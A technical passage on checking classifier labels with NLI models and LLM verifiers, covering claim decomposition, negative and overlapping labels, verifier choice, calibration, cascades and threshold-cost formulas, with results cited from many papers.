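Chausson and Ross (2024), in *Detecting Statements in Text*, define each category as a set of claims with a rule for combining them. The rule may require any one of the claims or several together, and a claim can also rule the category out. Suppose a company defines a false statement as untrue information about a refund or a delivery that the assistant did not correct in the same conversation. The program could test these three claims:

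- The assistant gave the customer untrue information about a refund.
- The assistant gave the customer untrue information about a delivery.
- The assistant corrected its own statement.

The label stands if the text entails either of the first two claims and does not entail the third. The third claim is an exclusion because some records contain no mention of a correction. Such a record would not entail "The assistant did not correct its statement", so a filter that required this sentence would reject the label.

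Chausson and Ross tested the method on texts that deny climate change. They split categories such as "Ice/permafrost/snow cover isn't melting" and added paraphrases, which gave 31 claims for six categories. To set each claim's threshold, the program repeatedly picked a text with a score near the current estimate, a person judged whether the text supported the claim, and the program moved the estimate up or down. This took about 19 judgements per claim, but for 22 of the 31 claims the program ran out of suitable texts before the estimate had settled.

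The method reached an F1 of 0.68 with 457 labelled texts, compared with 0.62 for a classifier trained on 23,436. F1 was only 0.09 when every claim used a threshold of 0.5. The tuned thresholds ranged from 0.34 to 0.99, so the same entailment score can count as a yes for one claim and a no for another.

Adding ten more claims raised recall by 10 points and lowered precision by 12. Each extra claim gives both true and false cases another way to pass. If each claim wrongly passes 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a rule that accepts any of six claims wrongly passes $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%, of false cases. Requiring every claim to pass has the opposite effect. With three claims that each pass 90% of the time when true, only $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of true cases get through.

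Splitting a label also doesn't guarantee consistent answers. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) divided hypotheses into their smallest claims and found that language models still struggled to judge them consistently. If a verifier accepts a compound sentence but rejects one of its necessary parts, the program can send that prediction to a person.

### Negative, residual and overlapping labels

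Negative labels such as "no false statement" are hard to confirm because a text rarely establishes that something didn't happen. For example, the record "The assistant told the customer the shop's opening hours" doesn't show that the hours were right. A filter can instead test the positive sentence "The assistant made a false statement to a customer" and keep the negative label if the entailment score is low.

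Sainz and colleagues compared the two approaches. One NLI model had an F1 of 30.1 with the template "X and Y are not related", and 45.7 when the system instead returned "no relation" if no other relation scored at least 0.5. However, the second approach treats a lack of support for any relation as evidence that there is none, so it doesn't suit a label such as "confirmed accurate".

The wording of a negation can also cause the verifier to make errors. Chausson and Ross suspected that their model confused claims such as "Glaciers are vanishing" and "Glaciers are not vanishing", so they wrote an opposite for every claim and accepted the claim only if it scored higher than its opposite. Precision rose by 2 points, recall fell by 1 and F1 stayed the same.

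"Other" and "none of the above" cause similar trouble. When Tai and Li had a language model sort reports of political violence into twelve categories, "Other" had the lowest F1, at 0.404, and the next lowest was 0.597. They advise stating positive conditions for a category where possible. If a category has none, the program can test every other label and keep "Other" only if they all fail, which requires one run of the verifier per label.

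A broad label can fail even when it has a positive definition. *EpiLens* (Perri, Cattuto and Paolotti, 2026) sorted papers on disease outbreaks by the data they used. The most common category, "Traditional", covered sources such as case counts and hospital admissions, but an NLI classifier almost never chose it. The classifier scored 0.018 on a measure of overlap with the correct labels, while always guessing the most common answer scored 0.843. Papers rarely describe their data as traditional, whereas those that use mobility data usually mention it. Concrete claims such as "The paper uses hospital admission counts" might work better because they are closer to the papers' wording.

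When labels overlap, one text can entail several hypotheses. The refund record supports both "false statement to a customer" and "refund problem". A check that tests each label separately will pass either, even if the guidelines allow only one.

Hogan and Shang (2025), in *Entangled Relations*, extended the method of Sainz and colleagues to handle such cases. They distinguish labels that exclude each other by definition, such as "positive correlation" and "negative correlation", from labels that exclude each other only because the task allows one answer. When training the verifier, they marked hypotheses for the first kind as contradictions and those for the second as neutral. A language model wrote the templates, and a filter removed hypotheses that didn't fit the kinds of things mentioned in the text. If several hypotheses passed, the system kept the one with the highest score.

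On BioRED, a collection of biomedical texts, the system had an F1 of 0.891, compared with 0.715 for the best conventional classifier. Its F1 fell to 0.853 without the contradiction labels and to 0.805 without the step that chooses the highest score. The system had been trained on the task's own data. The test also left out pairs with no annotated relation, so it was easier than checking a log in which most records belong to no category.

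Written rules may be enough for a few labels that people or models often confuse. In *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2026), a strong language model identifies pairs of labels that are easy to confuse and writes a rule for telling each pair apart. The user can turn such a rule into an exclusion. For example, "refund problem" might apply only if the assistant made no false statement about the refund.

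### Choosing the premise and supplying context

When the premise is the classified text, the program can use all of it or only the relevant part. A shorter premise contains fewer distractions, and some models handle long premises badly, as the next section explains. But shortening the text can remove evidence for the label, as it would in the refund record, where neither sentence supports "false statement" without the other.

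Reasons often depend on the text for their meaning. For example, someone who has just read the record will understand "It told her the money had gone out, but they never sent it", but other readers won't know who "it", "her" and "they" are. Rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense alone is called decontextualisation. This example might become "The assistant told the customer that the refund had gone out, but the company never sent it."

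Recent prompts break this into steps. The prompt in *TriQua* (2026) has the model read the claim by itself, mark words such as "he" or "this" that point to something outside it, and look for their meaning in the source. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the model replace a pronoun or abbreviation only if the full form appears in the question or context. If several reasonable readings remain, the model must report that it can't rewrite the sentence. A label filter can send such cases to a person.

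The rewriting should identify people and things without adding new facts to the reason. Suppose the reason is "The assistant talked to her about it." If the program expands this to "The assistant told the customer that the refund had been sent, but it had not", the reason-to-label check will pass a reason that the first-stage model did not produce.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) treats missing context as a problem only if including it would change the verdict. In the earlier example of a refund that would take five days, leaving out the waiting time made a true statement look false, but leaving out the customer's name would have made no difference.

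Automatic rewriting doesn't always help. In *Enoki* (2026), a program replaced pronouns before another system checked generated text for errors. Results improved on four of six test sets and got worse on two, with changes from −0.58 to +3.05 points. Changing the hypothesis is sometimes simpler. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, suggests that for texts that call Donald Trump "Mr. President", the hypothesis can say "supports the President".

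### Testing synonymous wordings

Burnham also recommends classifying the same texts with several synonymous hypotheses. In one test, nine wordings of "The author of this text supports Trump" gave correlations with the correct labels between 0.62 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect. The wordings differed only slightly, combining three ways of referring to the author with three verb phrases: "supports", "is pro" and "approves of".

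In a second test, on tweets about COVID-19, the two sets of hypotheses differed more. One used sentences such as "The author of this tweet believes masks are bad", with "masks are neutral" as the middle option. The other used "opposes wearing masks" and "does not express an opinion about wearing masks". The correlations were 0.70 for the first set and 0.75 for the second. The second set looks better worded, but its accuracy was only two percentage points higher, or about six of the 300 tweets, which could be chance.

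A user can run the same test on labels by writing several sentences that should mean the same thing and scoring one labelled sample with each. Two wordings can produce the same total but disagree on individual labels. If the NLI model accepts 370 of 600 labels with each wording but only 330 with both, the verdict on 80 labels depends on the phrasing, and those labels are good candidates for human review. If the model accepts far fewer labels with one wording than with the others, that wording may have added a condition, as "deceived" does.

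### Where conversion goes wrong

In a 2021 study of question answering, Chen and colleagues tested a full conversion of answers into premise-hypothesis pairs and examined its errors. The models are old, but the study is still useful because it separates conversion errors from verifier errors. Other tasks need their own conversions, such as those in ZARA, a method covered later.

One model combined each question and answer into a hypothesis, and another rewrote the answer sentence to stand alone as the premise. Leaving out either step made the results worse on average across five datasets. On two of them, however, the full passage worked better as the premise than the rewritten sentence.

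The 78.5% rejection rate and 82.5% acceptance rate in the earlier worked example came from a verifier trained only on MultiNLI. The correct answers in that test came from the dataset's answer key, but verifiers like this one were weak at ranking the system's own answers.

Chen and colleagues therefore made new training pairs from Natural Questions, a collection of questions from real users. They labeled a pair as entailed if the system's answer was right and as not entailed if it was wrong. These labels are convenient but imperfect, because a right answer may come from a passage that doesn't support it. A verifier trained on these pairs, alone or combined with MultiNLI, ranked answers about as well as the question-answering model's own confidence did.

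Combining the two scores worked better than either alone. A small classifier, tuned on 100 examples, weighted the answering model's confidence $p_{\text{QA}}$ and the entailment score $p_{\text{NLI}}$:

$$y = \text{logistic}(w_1 p_{\text{QA}} + w_2 p_{\text{NLI}})$$

This combination produced the F1 of 87.1 mentioned earlier, with the verifier trained on both kinds of pairs. A label filter could combine the entailment score with the first-stage model's confidence in the same way.

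The researchers then examined 300 errors by the verifier trained on both kinds of pairs, 100 from each of three datasets. The table shows their total counts across the three datasets.

| Cause | Accepted an answer marked wrong | Rejected an answer marked right |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty hypothesis | 5 | 2 |
| Faulty rewriting of the premise | 0 | 11 |
| Verifier misjudged the pair | 26 | 109 |
| Passage did not support the right answer | 0 | 67 |
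| Support was elsewhere in the passage | 0 | 31 |
| Answer key was wrong or too narrow | 49 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 220 |

Only 18 of the 300 errors came from the rewriting. In one, the question was "How old is the vice president of the United States?" and the system answered "Mike Pence". The conversion produced "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", which was true at the time but didn't answer the question. In another, the rewritten premise still contained "The work" instead of *The Art of War*, so the verifier rejected the correct author. A person who writes the hypothesis for each label can avoid most mistakes like the first, but problems with the premise can occur in any record. Another 31 errors occurred because the premise was a single sentence and the evidence was elsewhere in the passage.

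The 67 answers that were right but unsupported resemble the refund label with an irrelevant reason. In one case, the system's answer that John von Neumann developed the central processing unit matched the answer key, but the sentence it found mentioned only a paper he had distributed. Rejecting such an answer is correct if the user wants supported answers. Excluding these cases and the 49 faults in the answer key leaves 184 errors.

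The verifier was responsible for 135 of those 184. In one case, the premise was that Henry Flagler built a railroad in Florida and that "towns grew and farmland was cultivated along the rail line". The verifier rejected the hypothesis that these were results of the railroad's development. The conversion had produced a well-formed pair, but the model failed to make the inference.

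## Choosing the model that does the checking

Better wording can't prevent most of the errors that come from the verifier itself, but a better verifier might. A user has three main options:

- A small NLI model, such as a version of DeBERTa trained on the collections described earlier. It usually has fewer than a billion parameters.
- A large language model (LLM) with an instruction such as "Does this record support this statement? Use only the record."
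- A cascade, in which the small model settles the pairs it is confident about and an LLM judges the rest.

| | Small NLI model | LLM | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per check | Milliseconds of computing | One or more LLM calls | A small check for every pair, plus LLM calls for the unsettled ones |
| Input length | Best with a sentence or short passage | Long documents | Short passages first, longer text for the LLM if needed |
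| Score | A probability for every pair | Usually a verdict, with a probability that may mean little | A probability for settled pairs, a verdict for the others |
| Independence from a first-stage LLM | Probably higher | Probably lower, especially if it is the same model | Higher for settled pairs only |
| Typical errors | Rejects implied or scattered support | Fills gaps from memory, or rejects too much, depending on the model | Keeps the small model's confident mistakes |

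### Cost and input length

*PoQ-Judge* (2026), a framework for rating language models' answers, reports 13 milliseconds per judgement for MiniLM, one of its small models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that asking a nine-billion-parameter LLM about each claim five times and taking a vote used 18,678 tokens and 192 seconds per claim, or about 35 seconds per call. The tasks and machines differ, but the gap is large enough to matter when checking millions of records. For a few thousand records, both options are practical, and the choice should depend on their errors.

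A more expensive LLM is not necessarily a better verifier. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked eight LLMs whether web pages supported the claims that cited them. The 624 pairs of claims and pages came from one long report with planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B. Its F1 on supported claims was 0.750, compared with 0.649 for GPT-OSS-120B, but the 95% confidence intervals of all eight models overlapped. This test gives little reason to pay for the more expensive model, though a larger test might find a real difference.

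Long records are a greater problem for small models. BERT and RoBERTa, the basis of many NLI models, accept at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and most NLI training examples pair one sentence with another. A program can split a long record and test each piece, but this may separate facts that support the label only when taken together, like the two sentences of the refund record.

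Very short pieces are risky for the same reason. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tests a cascade with passages of 1 to 20 sentences. Performance was worst below five sentences and peaked at 15, with 94.3% accuracy. Longer passages did slightly worse, perhaps because they contained more irrelevant text.

A small model can still beat an LLM on long documents if it has suitable training data. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) tested ten open LLMs on 123 contracts, each paired with the same 17 statements. Gemma-4 26B was the most accurate of the ten, at 81.2%, or 82.7% in its best configuration. Span NLI BERT, a small model trained on other contracts labelled for those 17 statements, reached 86.9%. However, Gemma-4 26B was better at finding contradictions, with an F1 of 0.443 against 0.357.

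A user with fixed categories is in a similar position, because the same few hypotheses recur. The user can then train the small model on labelled records to make the distinctions the filter needs. Without such records, an LLM is a reasonable substitute.

### How much the score means

A threshold works only if correct predictions tend to score higher than incorrect ones. The NLI model in the cascade, a large DeBERTa, met this condition fairly well on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, and less consistently on the scientific claims in SciFact-Open.

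| NLI model's confidence | FEVER: claims | FEVER: right | SciFact-Open: claims | SciFact-Open: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 261 | 98.5% | 111 | 90.1% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 93 | 86.0% | 42 | 71.4% |
| 0.90–0.95 | 25 | 68.0% | 13 | 84.6% |

The last row has few claims, so its percentages are imprecise. But the table shows that a confidence of 0.97 doesn't mean a 97% chance of being right.

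LLMs also compute probabilities for the words they write, but these can be poor guides to correctness. Baratov and colleagues tested whether each model gave its label a higher probability when the label was right. Only the two smallest Gemma-4 models passed for all three relations in all three runs. Gemma-4 26B, the most accurate LLM, failed for every relation. One possible reason is that the models wrote an explanation before the label. Once the explanation reaches a conclusion, the model is almost certain to write the matching label, even if the explanation is wrong.

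Asking the model about the same claim several times gives a rougher score. The nine-billion-parameter model was right on 186 of 300 claims when asked once, and on 196 by a vote over five readings with the evidence passages in different orders. All five readings agreed on 200 claims. A user could accept only unanimous verdicts, which takes about five times as much computation, but would need to test on their own data whether those verdicts are more often correct.

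A high entailment score also shouldn't be taken as a sign that a reason is good, because a statement can follow from the text and still be useless, as the irrelevant refund reason showed. In *PoQ-Judge*, scores from a DeBERTa trained on NLI had a correlation of −0.363 with answer quality, compared with 0.747 for a DeBERTa trained to rate quality.

### When part of the evidence is missing

An unhelpful reason leaves out something that the label needs. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGROUND*, studied how verifiers handle such gaps. Each of their 1,625 items has a hypothesis and several facts that support it together. They tested the hypothesis under four conditions:

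- complete: all the necessary facts;
- redundant: all the necessary facts plus irrelevant ones;
- incomplete: only some of the necessary facts;
- uninformative: a set that includes irrelevant facts and lacks at least one necessary fact.

The verifier should accept the hypothesis in the first two conditions and reject it in the others. The items came from four datasets. EntailmentBank covers school science, WiCE contains claims from Wikipedia, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain questions that require several facts to answer. The researchers turned these questions into statements. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for one NLI model and two LLMs with complete and incomplete evidence.

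| Dataset | NLI-xxlarge: complete | NLI-xxlarge: incomplete | GPT-4o: complete | GPT-4o: incomplete | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: complete | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 76.8 | 83.5 | 97.4 | 34.4 | 85.3 | 67.9 |
| WiCE | 45.6 | 97.5 | 68.4 | 85.3 | 44.2 | 97.2 |
| HotpotQA | 82.2 | 93.2 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 67.0 | 95.0 |
| MuSiQue | 43.6 | 98.0 | 48.0 | 84.2 | 31.4 | 98.4 |

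On EntailmentBank, GPT-4o accepted almost two thirds of the hypotheses that were missing part of their supporting evidence. The researchers conclude that LLMs fill the gaps from memory. In one example, the hypothesis is that the northern hemisphere will have the most sunlight in summer, and the only evidence is that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet accepted the hypothesis, which is true, even though the evidence barely supports it.

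Strict labeling may explain some of the gap. The full evidence for the same hypothesis includes the fact that a hemisphere of the earth is a kind of place. If only that fact were missing, the test would still count the evidence as incomplete, even though most readers would supply the fact themselves, as NLI's common-sense standard allows. WiCE is probably a better guide to customer records, because its missing facts are often specific details such as the result of a vote. GPT-4o correctly rejected 85.3% of WiCE's incomplete cases.

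WiCE also shows that the NLI model rejected more than half of the supported claims. Across all four conditions, its precision was 96.9% and its recall was 43.9%, compared with 88.1% and 66.0% for GPT-4o.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more cautious than the other LLMs, and its recall on WiCE, 41.6%, was even lower than the NLI model's. All the LLMs tested date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current model would behave. A user can run a small version of the test by deleting the decisive sentence from some records and checking whether the verifier still accepts the label.

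Irrelevant facts usually made little difference, except on MuSiQue, where NLI-xxlarge accepted 43.6% of supported hypotheses without them but only 26.6% with them. This is another reason to remove irrelevant text from the premise when using a small model.

### Attestation bias in LLMs

The sunlight example resembles a more general error called attestation bias, in which an LLM accepts a hypothesis because it has memorized it as true. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias by pairing hypotheses with unrelated premises about the same people or places. For example, "George Bush lives in Texas" does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas". A model that relies on the premise should reject the entailment whether or not it has memorized who Bush is.

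The researchers first asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. A hypothesis was "attested" if the model called it true. They then compared how often the model accepted attested and other hypotheses:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{attested}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{not attested})$$

If a model accepted 40% of the attested hypotheses and 10% of the others, its bias would be 30 percentage points. The biases of the four models in the study ranged from 19.2 points for Llama-3-70B to 33.0 for Mistral-7B. Adding examples of step-by-step reasoning to the prompt lowered the range to 13.9–22.6 points.

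Fine-tuning the models on sound inferences about invented events worked better. For example, "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" entails "Steve Jobs died in London". The models can't judge such pairs from memory. The biases fell to between 6.0 and 13.0 points.

How much a model's memorized facts affect a label filter depends on the hypothesis. No model's training data should show whether an assistant misled a particular customer, so "The assistant made a false statement to a customer" should be fairly safe. A stated reason that mentions a famous person or a well-known company policy is riskier, because the model may accept it without support from the record. Pairing such reasons with unrelated records shows how often this happens, since nearly all of those pairs should fail the check.

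### Shortcuts in small NLI models

Small NLI models can also ignore the premise. Cheng, Li and colleagues cite 2018 work by Poliak and others, which found that the hypotheses in many NLI datasets contain clues to the right answer, and that models trained on the hypotheses alone could exploit them. These clues arise partly from how people write examples. For instance, someone asked for a false caption may simply add "not" or "nobody", so a model can learn to associate negation with contradiction.

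In a check against a fixed label, the hypothesis is always the same, so such a clue may push all the scores for that label up or down. This is another reason to give each label its own threshold. The problem is more serious in a text-to-reason check, where the hypothesis changes each time and a false reason can score higher than a true one because of its wording. Running the verifier with an empty or irrelevant premise can expose this, because a high score then can't come from the record.

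Word overlap is another possible shortcut. "The customer told the assistant that the refund had been sent" contains the same words as "The assistant told the customer that the refund had been sent", but neither sentence entails the other. A model that has learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment may accept the pair. This is easy to test by swapping the people in a few true reasons.

The small models' trouble with implied meaning also comes partly from their training data. Havaldar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell implied entailments from explicit ones and applied it to the standard collections. Implied entailments made up 3.7% of the entailments in MultiNLI and 9.3% in SNLI, but 15.7% in ANLI. This fits the earlier result that training on ANLI gave the best accuracy on implied entailments.

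LLMs from 2024 also had trouble with implied entailments. With eight examples in the prompt, their accuracy ranged from 60.8% for GPT-4o to 73.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet. A fine-tuned T5-XXL reached 88.5%. The task also required the models to tell implied entailments from explicit ones, so some of these errors wouldn't affect a filter that accepts both.

When the two kinds counted as a single relation, the extra training raised T5-XXL's accuracy on the new dataset from 77.8% to 90.9% and changed its results on four standard collections by at most 1.3 points. The benefit may not carry over fully to a new kind of text. A model trained only on the dataset's conversations scored 96.5% on conversations but 69.5% on descriptions of social situations. (The entailment verifier of Sanyal and others, covered later, is another fine-tuned model.)

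Specialist language makes checking harder. Clinical notes, for example, contain abbreviations, ungrammatical shorthand and several findings in a single phrase, and they often lose their tables and section headings before researchers receive them. *FACTEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) found that older models such as RoBERTa consistently did worse on these notes than LLMs such as GPT-4o. On 1,036 pairs labelled by clinical experts, GPT-4o had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.86. This means the experts judged about one in seven of the statements it accepted to be unsupported, although they agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.67).

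### Evidence that favours LLMs

Like the clinical result, *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2024) favours LLMs. Xing, Baldwin and Lau removed the citations to one piece of evidence from an explanation and asked people and models which sentences should cite it. The LLMs agreed with people much more than two NLI models did.

Context accounts for some of this difference. The LLMs received the whole explanation, but the NLI models received one sentence at a time. One explanation, about a post that asked people to share a photo of a sick boy, included the sentence "Such posts are typically part of a long-running scam". "Such posts" is unclear without the earlier sentences. Rewriting each sentence to make sense alone would have made the comparison fairer. The LLMs could also compare the sentences and pick the best match. The study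 didn't measure these effects separately, so it's unclear how much of the LLMs' advantage would remain without them.

A newer comparison, *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026), has a similar problem. It gave a DeBERTa NLI model and three small LLMs the same five sentences of evidence for each claim. On 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, the average F1 across the three relations was 0.794 for Qwen3 8B and 0.316 for DeBERTa.

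Much of DeBERTa's failure came from the rule for combining its scores. DeBERTa scored each sentence separately, and the program then compared entailment with contradiction and ignored the neutral probability. For one claim without enough evidence, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral. Entailment received 55.1% of the remaining 3%, or about 1.7% of the total, so the program labeled the claim as supported. Almost any sensible threshold on the entailment score would have rejected the claim.

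The researchers had tuned this rule only on claims that were supported or contradicted, so the tuning could not reveal the mistake. On the part of the final test that also lacked neutral claims, DeBERTa's accuracy was 74.3%, within the LLMs' range of 70% to 78%. LLMs may still be better at combining evidence from several sentences, but the overall scores greatly exaggerate their advantage.

### What newer LLM verifiers get wrong

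The LLMs in Leung and colleagues' test often made the opposite mistake to GPT-4o's on EntailmentBank, rejecting between 18.3% and 47.0% of the claims that the cited pages supported. The test also shows that a single F1 score can be misleading. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for 115 supported and 509 unsupported claims.

| Model | F1 | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Precision | Recall |
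|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 94 | 71 | 57% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 61 | 12 | 84% | 53% |

The two F1 scores are almost the same, but GPT-OSS-120B would suit a user who needs few false positives, while GPT-5.4-mini would suit one who needs to miss few true cases.

The eight models rejected between about 86% and nearly 100% of the claims with planted errors, depending on the kind of error, but they may not have relied on the cited pages to do so. For instance, one claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum, which a model could reject from memory. A better test of reliance would include true claims that the cited page doesn't support.

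LLMs are also much better at spotting wrong content than missing content. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs transcripts of medical consultations with pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single error. When the error was an addition or alteration, the model scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs, depending on the prompt design. When the error was a missing fact, it did so in only 50–63% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

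Listing the facts in the transcript and checking each one against the note helped somewhat. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound ones, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. This supports the earlier advice to test a positive statement, such as "The assistant mentioned the fee", when checking a label for missing information.

### Choosing a verifier with different errors

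A verifier should make few errors, and they should be different from the first-stage model's. In Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues' test, Qwen3 8B misjudged about 391 claims, and DeBERTa was right on 190 of them, even with the faulty scoring rule. But DeBERTa was also wrong on more than a thousand claims that Qwen3 judged correctly.

An LLM from another company may still make the same errors as the first-stage model. Among the eight LLMs in the citation test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed most often, on 93.6% of decisions. That figure includes decisions both models got right, so it doesn't directly measure shared errors. To check for those, a user can measure on a labelled sample how many of the first-stage model's wrong labels the verifier rejects, as a share of all its wrong labels.

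### Cascades and other combinations

The cascade in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* accepts a claim immediately if the NLI model's entailment score is above 0.99. An LLM, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges everything else, including claims that the NLI model would reject. If $s$ is the share of pairs that the small model settles, the average cost per pair is

$$c_{\text{NLI}} + (1 - s)\,c_{\text{LLM}}.$$

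The small model settled 261 of 659 claims on FEVER, which reduced LLM calls by about 40%, and the reduction on SciFact-Open was similar. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the LLM alone, at 94.0% against 93.3% on FEVER and 86.2% against 85.9% on SciFact-Open. These gains amount to about five claims on FEVER and one on SciFact-Open, so they may be due to chance, but there is no sign that making fewer LLM calls lowered accuracy.

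The saving would be smaller for a filter that receives mostly wrong labels, because this cascade settles only acceptances. If 18% of labels were supported, as in the citation test, even a perfect small model could save only 18% of the calls. The program could also reject pairs with very low scores straight away, but that rule would need its own test, since small models often give low scores to implied support. The LLM also never sees the small model's confident mistakes. On SciFact-Open, these were 11 of the 111 claims it settled. (A later section covers the cascade in KGHaluBench.)

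Another option is to run both models on every pair and accept a label only if they agree. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tried this with their three LLMs. For Mistral 7B, precision on supported claims rose from 0.75 to 0.82, but recall fell from 0.82 to 0.62. For Qwen3 8B, precision stayed at 0.94 and recall fell from 0.63 to 0.49. Across all three relations, the rule corrected 11 of Qwen3's wrong labels but overturned 133 correct ones. A better rule for DeBERTa's scores might have changed this result.

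*INTEGROUND* instead added the NLI model's verdict to the LLM's prompt. The LLMs then rejected more hypotheses with missing evidence, but also more with full support. This option requires running both models, and the LLM's answer can still contradict a correct NLI verdict.

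## Setting the threshold and testing the filter

Whichever verifier a user chooses, the program ends up passing or rejecting each label. Three quantities determine what this does to a set of labels:

- π, the share of the first-stage model's labels that are right;
- *s*, the share of right labels that the verifier passes;
- *f*, the share of wrong labels that the verifier passes.

Of all the labels, a share π*s* are right and pass, and a share (1 − π)*f* are wrong and pass. Precision after filtering is therefore

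$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f},$$

and the denominator is the coverage. The table applies this to 1,000 labels and a verifier with *s* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.30. The half labels are averages over many batches.

| | 80% right before filtering | 95% right before filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels kept | 680 | 807.5 |
| Wrong labels kept | 60 | 15 |
| Right labels lost | 120 | 142.5 |
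| Wrong labels removed | 140 | 35 |
| Precision after filtering | 91.9% | 98.2% |
| Coverage | 74% | 82% |

The verifier is equally good in both columns, but a more accurate first-stage model produces fewer wrong labels for it to catch and more correct ones for it to reject by mistake. When the first-stage model is 95% accurate, the filter discards about four correct labels for each wrong one.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of right labels for each wrong one. Filtering multiplies the odds by *s*/*f*, here 2.83, so odds of 4 to 1 become 11.3 to 1. If *s* equals *f*, the filter has the same effect as deleting labels at random.

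Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the rise in precision the verifier gain, which is 11.9 points in the first column and 3.2 in the second. They recommend measuring this gain rather than the verifier's accuracy, which can mislead. When 95% of the labels are correct, this verifier gives the correct verdict on 842.5 of the 1,000, while a verifier that passed every label would be correct on 950 without raising precision.

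### What each mistake costs

Let $C_w$ be the cost of keeping a wrong label and $C_r$ the cost of losing a right one. Filtering pays if the errors it removes would have cost more than the right labels it loses:

$$(1-\pi)(1-f)\,C_w > \pi(1-s)\,C_r$$

Rearranging gives the break-even cost ratio:

$$\frac{C_w}{C_r} > \frac{\pi(1-s)}{(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

In the first column this ratio is 120/140, or 0.86, so the filter is worth using even if both mistakes are equally bad. In the second it is 142.5/35, or 4.1, so the filter is worth using only if a wrong label does more than four times as much harm as a missing one. That may be true if someone will publish each false statement by name, but it probably isn't if the labels are only used for a monthly count.

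### Why shared errors raise *f*

The share *f* depends only on the labels that the first-stage model got wrong, so it rises if the same wording misleads both models.

Suppose the verifier passes 20% of wrong labels when the first-stage model made an isolated mistake, and 80% when the text's wording misled both models. If one wrong label in six comes from misleading wording, *f* is 5/6 × 0.20 + 1/6 × 0.80 = 0.30. If half do, *f* is 0.50, and precision in the first column falls from 91.9% to 87.2%.

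Lu and colleagues looked for this effect in 37 models on nine tasks, from Sudoku to general knowledge. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Models gained least from checking themselves and most from a verifier in another family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. When two models both miss a question, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to a figure cited in Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026).

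Song's own experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether a second model helps because it is different or because it is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code and text, which contained 150 planted errors. One review by Opus in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. But this pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer.

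A different kind of model may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with models built specifically to make judgements, and found that both tended to err in the same places and that combining them in a cascade helped little.

An upgrade to the first-stage model can also change *f*. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that the wrong outputs of stronger models pass fixed checks more often. An upgrade may therefore raise both π and *f*. Either increase makes the filter less useful, so the user should measure *f* again.

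### What to do after a failed check

A rejected label is often right. In the example, 46% of the rejected labels are right when the first-stage model is 80% accurate, and 80% are right when it is 95% accurate. The next table shows what happens to 1,000 labels under three ways of handling rejected labels. It assumes that a human reviewer is always correct and, for the last row, that the task has only two labels.

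| Response | 80% before: right | 80% before: wrong | 95% before: right | 95% before: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 800 | 200 | 950 | 50 |
| Drop rejected labels | 680 | 60 | 807.5 | 15 |
| Send them to a person | 940 | 60 | 985 | 15 |
| Switch to the other label | 820 | 180 | 842.5 | 157.5 |

**Dropping** the label takes the least work, but if the program removes "false statement" and keeps the record, later users may assume that nobody made a false statement. Marking the record "undecided" avoids this.

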